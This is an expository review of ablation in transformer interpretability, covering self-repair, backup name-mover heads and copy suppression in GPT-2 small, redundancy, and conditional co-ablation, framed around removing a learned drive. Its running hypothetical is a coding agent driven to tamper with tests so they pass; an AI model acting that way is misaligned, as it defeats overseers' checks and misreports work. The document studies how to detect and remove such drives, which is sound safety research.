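# Self-repair and redundant pathways as obstacles to removing a learned drive by ablation

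## How ablation tests a component, and what it means to remove a drive

Ablation tests what a part of a neural network does. A researcher switches the part off, runs the network again and measures how the output changes. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks. It might also remove an unwanted tendency that a network learned in training, if someone can find the part responsible and delete it.

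Trained networks often hold the same information in more than one place, and their later parts often partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one. In either case, the network may still behave much the same after an ablation, and a researcher who looks only at its behaviour will underestimate the removed part's role. How serious this problem is depends on what the ablation measures.

### The transformer and its logits

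Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described this vector as a residual stream, a running sum that starts with a representation of the token. Every layer then adds its output to the sum. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

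Each layer contains attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, blocks of artificial neurons). Attention heads move information between positions, for example by copying a name from the beginning of a sentence into the vector at the end. MLPs transform the information at one position at a time. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the attention output and the MLP output. The heads within a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output, so a researcher can replace one head without changing the others in that layer. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do cancel earlier material by adding its negative.

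After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Most ablation studies measure the logit of a single token, usually the correct or most likely one, or the difference between two tokens' logits. They use logits because the final stream is a sum and the matrix is linear, so as long as the rescaling factor stays fixed, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use these terms to measure how much each head contributes to the correct next token's logit.

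### What takes the place of the deleted output

Ablating a component means replacing its output, because the network cannot run without some value there. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with its output on a different input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect of ablation varied a good deal from one replacement to the next.

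Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. If a component's output normally stays near some large constant vector, setting it to zero changes it drastically. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later layers lose information about the input. In spoofing, the replacement carries wrong information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts performance least. On a name-completion task in the language model GPT-2 small, the damage under this best constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage under zero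 ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. Most of the damage measured by these usual methods on this task is therefore spoofing. Ablation can overstate a component's importance because of spoofing, as well as understate it because other parts compensate.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant. This helps researchers isolate one language skill while leaving general grammar alone, but it can prevent them from deleting a tendency. If a component carries a tendency that is equally active on every prompt in the set, its average output still contains the tendency, and so does its output on any other prompt in the set, so neither method removes it. The comparison inputs have to include some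 on which the tendency is absent, and these may be hard to find for a tendency that operates almost everywhere.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these methods on one scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, a component's normal value counts as +1, its value on the partner prompt as −1, and the midpoint, where the component no longer distinguishes the two, as 0. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale depend on the data and differ from prompt to prompt. Two studies that both "ablated" a component may therefore have removed quite different amounts of its signal.

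Directional ablation is a finer instrument. It leaves the components in place and deletes one direction from an activation vector. For an activation h and a direction r of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula h′ = h − (h·r)r subtracts that much. Since r·r = 1, the dot product of h′ with r is h·r − h·r = 0, so nothing along r remains. For example, if h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Everything at right angles to r stays the same, which in a model with thousands of dimensions is all but one of them. Researchers often take r from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Applying the formula at one layer does not stop later layers from adding r back.

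### Direct and total effect

Ablating a component removes its own term from the logit and changes the input to every later component that used its output. The direct effect is the change in the logit from removing that term alone, while the total effect also includes the changes in the later components' outputs.

McGrath and colleagues define both with the do-operator from the theory of causal inference, in which do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter forces the variable Z to the value z′, whatever value its causes would have given it. Let u be the prompt, Y the logit, Z the component's output, M the outputs of all the other components, and m(u) the values that M takes in the intact network. Then

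total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. To calculate its direct effect, a researcher can multiply the change in the component's output by the final matrix while holding the rescaling factor fixed. This doesn't require running the rest of the network again.

Ablating a component removes its own contribution to the logit and can also change the contributions of later components. With the rescaling factor fixed, the total effect equals the direct effect plus all of these later changes. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect if later components build on the ablated component's signal, because their changes then add to the loss. If they instead oppose the signal or take over its function, their changes offset the loss and the total effect shrinks. McGrath and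 colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. They called the increased contribution from later attention layers, which accounts for part of the shortfall, the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation score alone would understate the head's direct contribution in the intact network by more than half.

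### What counts as removing a learned drive

A learned drive is a structure, acquired in training, that pushes a system's behaviour towards some outcome across many situations. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They call any computation inside an AI that influences its actions a "cognitive pattern", and they measure a pattern's influence by how far it is counterfactually responsible for those actions, meaning how much it shifts their probabilities and in how many contexts. In their terms, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result, such as high reward.

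They caution that describing a system as having a motivation is a way of predicting its behaviour, and doesn't imply that the system contains a corresponding mechanism. They also describe "kludges", in which several motivations, some active only in certain contexts, together produce behaviour that earns high reward. An observer could easily mistake such a collection for a single drive, but there would be no single component to ablate.

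Suppose that a coding agent has a drive to make tests pass, by tampering with them if necessary, and that a researcher suspects that a particular attention head is responsible. The weakest claim the researcher could make is that the head's output predicts when the agent will tamper. A stronger claim is that the tampering depends on the head, so that ablating the head changes how often the agent tampers. An even stronger claim is that deleting the head removes the drive, which means that nothing left in the network pushes the agent towards passing tests by any available means, in any situation where something used to.

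Correlation is a poor guide to whether a model's output depends on a component. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe accurately recovered the count from the positions where the objects appear, but replacing the activations at those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, such replacements flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count there.

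Showing that a behaviour depends on a component does not establish that ablating the component removes the drive. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that an intervention shows a change in average behaviour on the prompts tested, but does not rule out other pathways that would suffice for the same behaviour. Their running example is refusal, a chatbot's habit of declining harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, the result supports a claim about the tested conditions, but does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model. Barez and colleagues make the same point about work that steers refusal along a single direction, since other, unidentified structures may also affect refusal. Joshi and colleagues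 annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to the field's young vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

The coding agent could stop tampering after the ablation and still have the drive, for several reasons. The head may carry the drive only in the kind of task that the researcher tested. It may supply something the drive uses, such as the location of the test file, in which case the drive remains and tampering resumes once another head supplies the location. Spoofing could also have garbled the agent's work so badly that it no longer does anything effectively, including tampering. *Removing* the drive therefore has to meet two conditions that, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers already apply to erasing information from a network: the intervention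 must be complete with respect to its target and selective with respect to everything else. Compensation can leave the removal incomplete. It also means that continued tampering after the ablation doesn't show that the agent never relied on that head.

### Redundancy and self-repair

An intact network is redundant when two or more components or directions each carry enough of a signal to support the behaviour without the others. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe uses the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations recovers y perfectly from the second number. That copy was there before the ablation, so nothing in the network had to react for the new probe to work. Whether the behaviour survives depends on which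 copy the later layers use.

In self-repair, later parts of the network change their output after an ablation, which offsets some of the loss. An experimenter can distinguish self-repair from redundancy by ablating a component while holding later components at their values from the intact run. This removes any recovery due to self-repair, while a redundant component contributes as it did before. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method in GPT-2 small to backup heads, which contribute more to a task once the usual heads are gone, and performance fell sharply.

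A backup can be harder to find than a redundant copy, which matters when an edit has to cover every part that carries a drive. A redundant copy is in principle visible in the intact network, where a freshly trained probe may detect it, but a backup may be invisible there. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in the output's sensitivity to it and in the effect of ablating it alone. No score built from those measurements can distinguish the two until the primary component is removed. Listing the parts that carry a drive in the intact network and then deleting them would therefore miss such a backup.

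The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair often comes from a counterweight, a later component that already opposes the signal in the intact network and opposes it less when the signal weakens. The component's output changes only after the ablation, but the mechanism behind the change was already there. In the simplest case, a counterweight holds no second copy of the signal. Its weaker opposition reduces the measured effect of the ablation without giving the behaviour a new source, so it is a smaller obstacle to removing a drive than a true backup would be.

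Nearly all of these measurements concern the next token. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, Ahmad and colleagues used true-or-false verdicts, and Rushing and Nanda, who used ordinary training text, describe their restriction to direct effects as a strong limitation. A drive affects behavior over many tokens and in many situations, so applying these results to drives is an inference that could be wrong. Compensation may be weaker for some drives than for factual recall, since Rushing and Nanda remark that certain basic heads, such as those that copy earlier patterns in a text, do not seem to undergo self-repair. Compensation may also be stronger, because whatever an agent writes becomes part of its later input, and a plan it has already written could sustain a drive through a pathway that single-token experiments do not test.

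## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

The idea of a backup head comes from research on one grammatical task in GPT-2 small. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, few enough for researchers to test every head. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the heads that perform the task, removed the three that seemed to produce the answer, and found that the model still answered correctly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained part of this recovery in *Copy Suppression*.

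### The task and the circuit

The task is indirect object identification. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", because John is the giver. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by subtracting the repeated name's logit from the correct name's logit. Later papers also call this difference the margin. Across 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

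A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining one. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. With every other head ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

The first steps happen at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information in another way. In ordinary text, they continue repeated patterns by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier. To do this, they rely on previous-token heads, which store information about each token at the position just after it. At the second "John", an induction head therefore attends to the word after the first "John", which also reveals where the first "John" was.

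S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Their output steers the three name movers' attention away from both occurrences of "John", so the name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. They copy other names too. When Wang and colleagues simulated each name mover attending to a single name, that name ranked in the top five of the head's output in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

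Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. The remaining eight heads in the circuit are the backup name movers.

### How Wang and colleagues found the backups

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that act directly on the output. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the output with the one it makes on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held all other heads at their normal values. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 pushed the output towards the correct name, while 10.7 and 11.10 pushed it away. The first number is the layer, counting from 0, and the second is the head.

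Most groups in the circuit contain several heads with similar functions, so the researchers wanted to be sure they hadn't missed a name mover. They mean-ablated all three name movers they had found at once, using averages over sentences with three unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors.

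"Interpretability in the Wild" calls eight of these heads backup name movers. They were the heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off the paper describes as arbitrary. In the intact model, four of them resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mostly follow "John". The label therefore describes what a head contributed after one particular ablation, and heads that share it may work in different ways.

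Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have reacted to the ablation. A head receives input only from earlier layers, and these two are in layer 9, the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third. Their outputs are therefore the same before and after the ablation, and only the rescaling of the final residual stream can change their effect on the logits. Ahmad and colleagues excluded both heads from their tests for this reason. At most, these two are redundant copies that were already active.

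The list of backups is probably also incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, reasoning that performance should fall equally in both if the circuit contains everything the model uses. This held when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. So when some sets of heads are removed, the model's answer depends heavily on heads outside the 26.

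### How much of the loss other heads make up

Gong and colleagues measured the effect again in July 2026, using a single sentence template and zero ablation. The intact model's margin on their prompts was 2.57 logits, and ablating the three name movers reduced it by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If the heads contributed independently, that ratio would be 1. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that predict the effects of interventions, also reproduced the backup behaviour by ablating whole groups of heads.

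Gong and colleagues attribute the small drop to the backups, but their own figures for the direct contribution of each group give the backups only about half of the credit:

| Source | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else (remainder) | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
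| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The ablation removed 2.52 logits of support for "Mary", and the heads left intact restored 2.28. The backup heads supplied 1.11 of the restored logits, and the other 133 heads supplied slightly more. But the backup heads matter more when choosing what to remove next, because they provide nearly three quarters of the remaining support for "Mary" (1.68 of 2.29 logits).

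Even so, the behaviour continues when the backups cannot react. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57 logits. That left about 1.7 logits in favour of "Mary", so on average the model would still choose the correct name. The frozen backups still made their usual contribution, and all the heads outside the group could still respond.

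A name mover's measured importance depends heavily on what the rest of the model is doing, because other heads can supply the answer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that head 9.9 contributed 2.575 when the rest of the model processed an altered input, but only 0.294 when the rest of the model processed the original sentence. The four backups that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th among the model's 144 heads on the first measure and between 15th and 128th on the second. A researcher who ranked heads by the second measure could easily overlook them.

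### Copy suppression

The 133 other heads include the two negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that its main role is what they call copy suppression. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of the word that the model is currently predicting.
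3. The head lowers that word's logit, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is one of the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends most strongly to that token. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

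In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers make the model predict "Mary". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit. When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly by the time these two heads run, so they attend to it less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the input that the two heads receive from the name movers. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names.

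Suppose that the name movers add 3 logits to the margin, a suppressing head subtracts 1, and the rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 3. Without the name movers, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, so its contribution goes to 0 and the margin falls by 2, to 1. Since the name movers were contributing 3, this counts as 1 logit of self-repair, even though no component supports "Mary" more than it did before.

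Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to "Mary" while the name movers are predicting it and more once the name movers stop. They raise the logit of whatever they attend to. A repaired output can thus come from backup heads raising the correct logit more or negative heads lowering it less, and the ablation score alone doesn't show which happened. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair by later heads on this task to the two negative heads. Ahmad and colleagues, who tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11 with a different method, also found that head 10.7 responded far more strongly than any other.

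A researcher trying to delete the behaviour should not simply remove every head whose contribution rose after the ablation, because some of those heads suppress the behaviour, and deleting them from the intact model would make it stronger.

McDougall and colleagues also looked for the signal that suppresses the backups. They deleted the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the name movers' output and passed the result to the part of each later head that determines where it attends. Most backups hardly changed, so the signal must lie mainly in other directions. This suggests that deleting only the "Mary" direction could remove the name movers' direct support for the answer without causing most of the backups to take over, whereas ablating the whole heads also removes the suppressing signal. The experiment did not test such an edit, since it changed only the later heads' input.

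### Whether the backups are dedicated spares

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages it to work even when parts are missing.

Later evidence suggests that the backup heads are not dedicated spares. Rushing and Nanda ran the model on more general text and saw backup heads moving names there too, though they do not say how often. They also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to move names.

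Rushing and Nanda propose that name movers and backup heads respond to the same cue in the residual stream, which indicates that a name needs to be copied. The name movers are mostly in earlier layers, so they respond first, and their output cancels the cue. If a researcher ablates them, the cue remains and later heads respond to it.

The measurements by Gong and colleagues fit this explanation better than the idea of spare heads that switch on after a failure. The eight backups already contribute 0.57 logits in the intact model. Head 10.6 gives "Mary" 0.29 of its attention before any ablation, and its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are ablated. The backups also respond gradually. As the researchers scaled down the name movers' output a quarter at a time, the size of the backups' output rose in nearly equal steps, to 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% above normal.

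The regular name movers also have other functions. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method that infers what a head does from its weights alone. The method classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them, but it also found that each of the five performs many other operations. Ablating every head that can move a name would therefore probably damage other abilities.

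If Rushing and Nanda are right, a behaviour can have backups without any training pressure to survive damage. It would be enough for several heads to be able to perform the behaviour and respond to the same cue, and for the earlier heads to normally cancel that cue. A learned drive could also meet those conditions, but no one has shown this with the name-moving heads, which only choose a single word.

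## Why removing one cause at a time understates redundant causes

When two components can each supply the same signal, either one may seem unimportant when ablated alone, even though the behaviour depends entirely on the pair. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small are a partial example.

### Two pathways with the same signal

Suppose pathways A and B each supply 3 logits in favour of some token, and the network outputs the larger of the two values instead of their sum. The intact output is max(3, 3) = 3. Removing A leaves it at max(0, 3) = 3, and removing only B also leaves it at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0.

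Adding up the two single results would predict a joint loss of 0. The interaction term is the difference between the actual joint loss and that prediction. Writing L for the loss from a removal,

I(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B) = 3 − 0 − 0 = 3

Here the interaction accounts for the whole effect, so no amount of care in measuring L(A) and L(B) would have revealed it.

With a third copy, C, pairwise tests also miss the effect. Removing any two of the three still leaves one that supplies 3 logits, so the loss from removing one or two copies is 0, and so is every pairwise interaction. Removing all three causes a loss of 3 logits. The three-way interaction, which is this joint loss minus the single losses and pairwise interactions, is therefore 3. With ten copies, removing any nine or fewer causes no loss.

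Redundancy in real networks is usually partial. Gong and colleagues ablated the two groups of name-moving heads in GPT-2 small separately and then together. The margin fell by 0.28 logits without the three name movers, by 0.30 without the eight backups, and by 1.30 without either group. If each group is treated as one pathway, the interaction term is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so more than half of the joint loss appears only when both groups are removed.

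The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, is one way to avoid giving redundant components a score of zero. It averages the drop caused by removing each pathway over every possible order of removal. If A is removed first, the drop is 0, and removing B then causes a drop of 3. If B is removed first, the drops are reversed. Each pathway therefore gets 1.5, and with three copies each gets 1. For the two groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the same calculation gives 0.64 logits to the name movers and 0.66 to the backups. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea to individual neurons in *Neuron Shapley*. An exact calculation requires measuring the drop for every possible subset of components, so in practice researchers estimate it from samples.

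### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. In a standard example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The obvious test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The forest would have burned without the lightning, and also without the match, so by this test neither caused the fire.

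The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, that handle such cases. Their earlier definitions allow a test in which the match was never dropped. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Preventing the fire then requires removing both the lightning and the match, so the two together are the cause and each is only part of it.

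A researcher can ablate B in a network that has already lost A, which matches the earlier definitions, or ablate A and B together as one unit, which matches the later one. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. This gives 1/2 for each of two copies and 1/3 for each of three, the same fractions as the Shapley value in these examples. In an ablation study, k is the smallest number of other components that the researcher has to remove before removing the component being tested changes the outcome.

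### Switching off and restoring

Research on finding circuits automatically describes the same structure with logic gates. At an OR gate, either input is enough. At an AND gate, the output needs both. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how an ordinary network can form an OR gate. For inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, the formula

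1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. They built a one-layer transformer with two heads that computes this formula and ran three circuit-finding methods on a prompt for which both heads output 1. None of the methods identified both heads.

The formula explains why such methods struggle. Some searches delete parts one at a time and keep each deletion that doesn't change the output. Such a search deletes the first head, keeps the second because it now matters, and returns a circuit with one head. That circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but deleting its head from the full network would change nothing, because the discarded head would still be there. Gradient-based methods estimate importance from the slope of the output with respect to each input. At x = y = 1 the formula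 is flat in both directions, so both heads get a score of zero. Conmy and colleagues note that later gradient-based methods performed very well overall but were no better at finding OR gates.

Restoring one component at a time, instead of removing it, solves the problem for a simple OR gate. The researcher runs the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour (the clean run) and on a similar prompt that doesn't (the corrupted run). Noising, or resample ablation, replaces one component's value in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run. Denoising restores one component's clean value in the corrupted run. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, noising either input of an OR gate has no effect because the other input is still intact, while denoising either one restores the output. With an AND gate, noising either input destroys the output, but denoising only one has no effect because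 the other is still corrupted.

The table shows the results of both tests on pathways A and B under three rules for combining the pathways' effects. In every case, the output is 3 logits with both pathways intact and 0 with both removed.

| Output | Loss from removing A | Gain from restoring A | Interaction | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of 3 and 3 (OR) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 + 1.5 (sum) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
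| Smaller of 3 and 3 (AND) | 3 | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |

The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to what to delete because it is the same in all three rows. To delete the signal completely, a researcher must remove both pathways in the OR and sum cases but can remove either one in the AND case. The effects of removing A and of restoring A, taken together, do distinguish the three cases.

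*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running a circuit search in both directions for this reason, which takes little extra computation, and calls the additive case an ADDER gate. Noising finds AND and ADDER gates, so a gate that appears only under denoising is an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that using one direction alone can also give a misleading partial answer. When a search restores the inputs of an AND gate one after the other, restoring the first doesn't change the output, so the search marks that input as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring the second then brings the output back, so the search reports only the second input.

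Restoration works much better than removal when there are many copies. If each of ten copies can bring the output back by itself, ten restoration tests find them all, whereas removal shows nothing unless all ten are removed. Restoration works less well for backups that other components suppress, because it puts back the value a head had in the clean run, when the name movers were active and the backup was partly suppressed. Head 10.6's direct contribution triples once the name movers are ablated, so restoring its clean output would directly supply only about a third of what it contributes after the ablation. Like mean and resample ablation, restoration also needs inputs on which the behaviour is absent.

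### The number of combinations

A researcher limited to ablation could try removing components in combination. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, few enough to test. Gong and colleagues ablated all 144 heads one at a time on 48 prompts in 2.9 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, all the pairs would take about three and a half minutes and all the triples under three hours. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, a single pass over the heads took 180 seconds, so all the pairs would take about a day. All the triples would take about a year, and that search would still miss a signal with four copies.

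The numbers are much larger for MLP neurons, since GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them, or about 679 million pairs. There is also evidence that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, switched neurons off and found that they usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. This alone doesn't establish that any single neuron could carry the fact, because a model that adds up many small contributions would also still get the fact right after losing a few.

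Shone and Dunlap conclude that models recall facts through several paths, and that the neurons on these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher might therefore identify a redundant group of neurons by the concepts they represent, without testing combinations. But deleting the whole group would probably have side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" when the model names either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing the neuron to erase one of these facts could weaken the other.

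Geneticists faced the same problem and systematically tested pairs of genes. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, but only about 1,000 are individually essential under standard laboratory conditions. Costanzo and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, built more than 23 million yeast strains with mutations in two genes each. About 550,000 of these double mutants, roughly one in forty, grew worse than expected from the two single mutants. Some of these interactions occur because the two genes back each other up, and others because both mutations weaken the same process. Kuzmin and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic analysis of complex genetic interactions*, studied triple mutants and estimated that there are about 100 times as many three-gene interactions as two-gene ones.

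### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by starting from components that the researcher already knows to be important, which they call the primary set. Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for other components that matter more once the primary set is gone. In GPT-2 small the primary set S is the three name movers, and the candidates are the other 141 heads. The procedure is:

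1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set at once. The resulting logits are the new baseline.
4. Ablate each candidate together with the primary set and record the change from the new baseline.
5. Score each candidate by the size of its change in step 4 minus the size of its change in step 2, and rank the candidates by this score.

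In symbols, for a candidate u,

score(u) = E(change from ablating u after S) − E(change from ablating u alone)

E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor E. Because E covers every token, the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer. For each backup head, less than 1% of the measured effect lay along the difference between the two names' logits, so a score based only on that difference would have captured little of the effect.

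In the two-pathway example, with A as the primary set, ablating B causes no drop at step 2 and a drop of 3 at step 4. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the procedure takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts, compared with 10,296 for all pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B it took six minutes.

The subtraction in step 5 filters out heads that were important all along. It also helps filter out heads such as 10.7, which suppress the answer, but less so after the ablation. Conditional co-ablation tends to give such a head a lower score because ablating it has a smaller effect once its suppression weakens. When Gong and colleagues instead ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the correct name rose, head 10.7 repeatedly appeared among the top eight.

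### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues' proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look like an irrelevant component rests on a small example. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, let b be the backup's activation, and let w be the change in the logits that produces the behaviour. Then

logits = rest + [q + (1 − q)b]w

An irrelevant component n does not appear in this formula. In the intact model, q, b and n are all 1. Because q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so neither ablating b nor adjusting it slightly has any effect, just as with n. Removing the primary set makes q 0, and the bracket then equals b. The backup now supplies all of w, so ablating it destroys the behaviour, while ablating n still has no effect.

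The proof applies to measurements that consider each component separately. Comparing components with each other in the intact model can reveal more. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their output strength rose and fell with that of the name movers. This ranking found the documented backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did, without any ablation. It succeeded partly because it favoured late layers, where all eight backups are. Among heads in the last three layers, it did clearly worse than conditional co-ablation.

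A second result explains what the score picks up. The effect of ablating u after S equals its effect alone plus every interaction term that includes u and at least one member of S. If C is the candidate and A and B are the primary set, then

L(C after A and B) = L(C) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

In the example with three copies, this is 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. The method gets the total from two ablations of C without calculating each term, although terms of opposite sign can cancel. A version limited to pairwise interactions would give C a score of zero. In GPT-2 small, a pairwise version did nearly as well as the full method but needed twice as many runs, so most of the useful signal in that model seems to be pairwise.

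### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues identified. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Ranking method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Gradients averaged between zero and the intact value | 0.581 |
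| Ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after the name movers, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Similarity to the name movers' activity | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Comparing importance before and after removing the name movers seems to matter more than how importance is measured. The best gradient method reached 0.938 when the researchers applied it in both states and took the difference.

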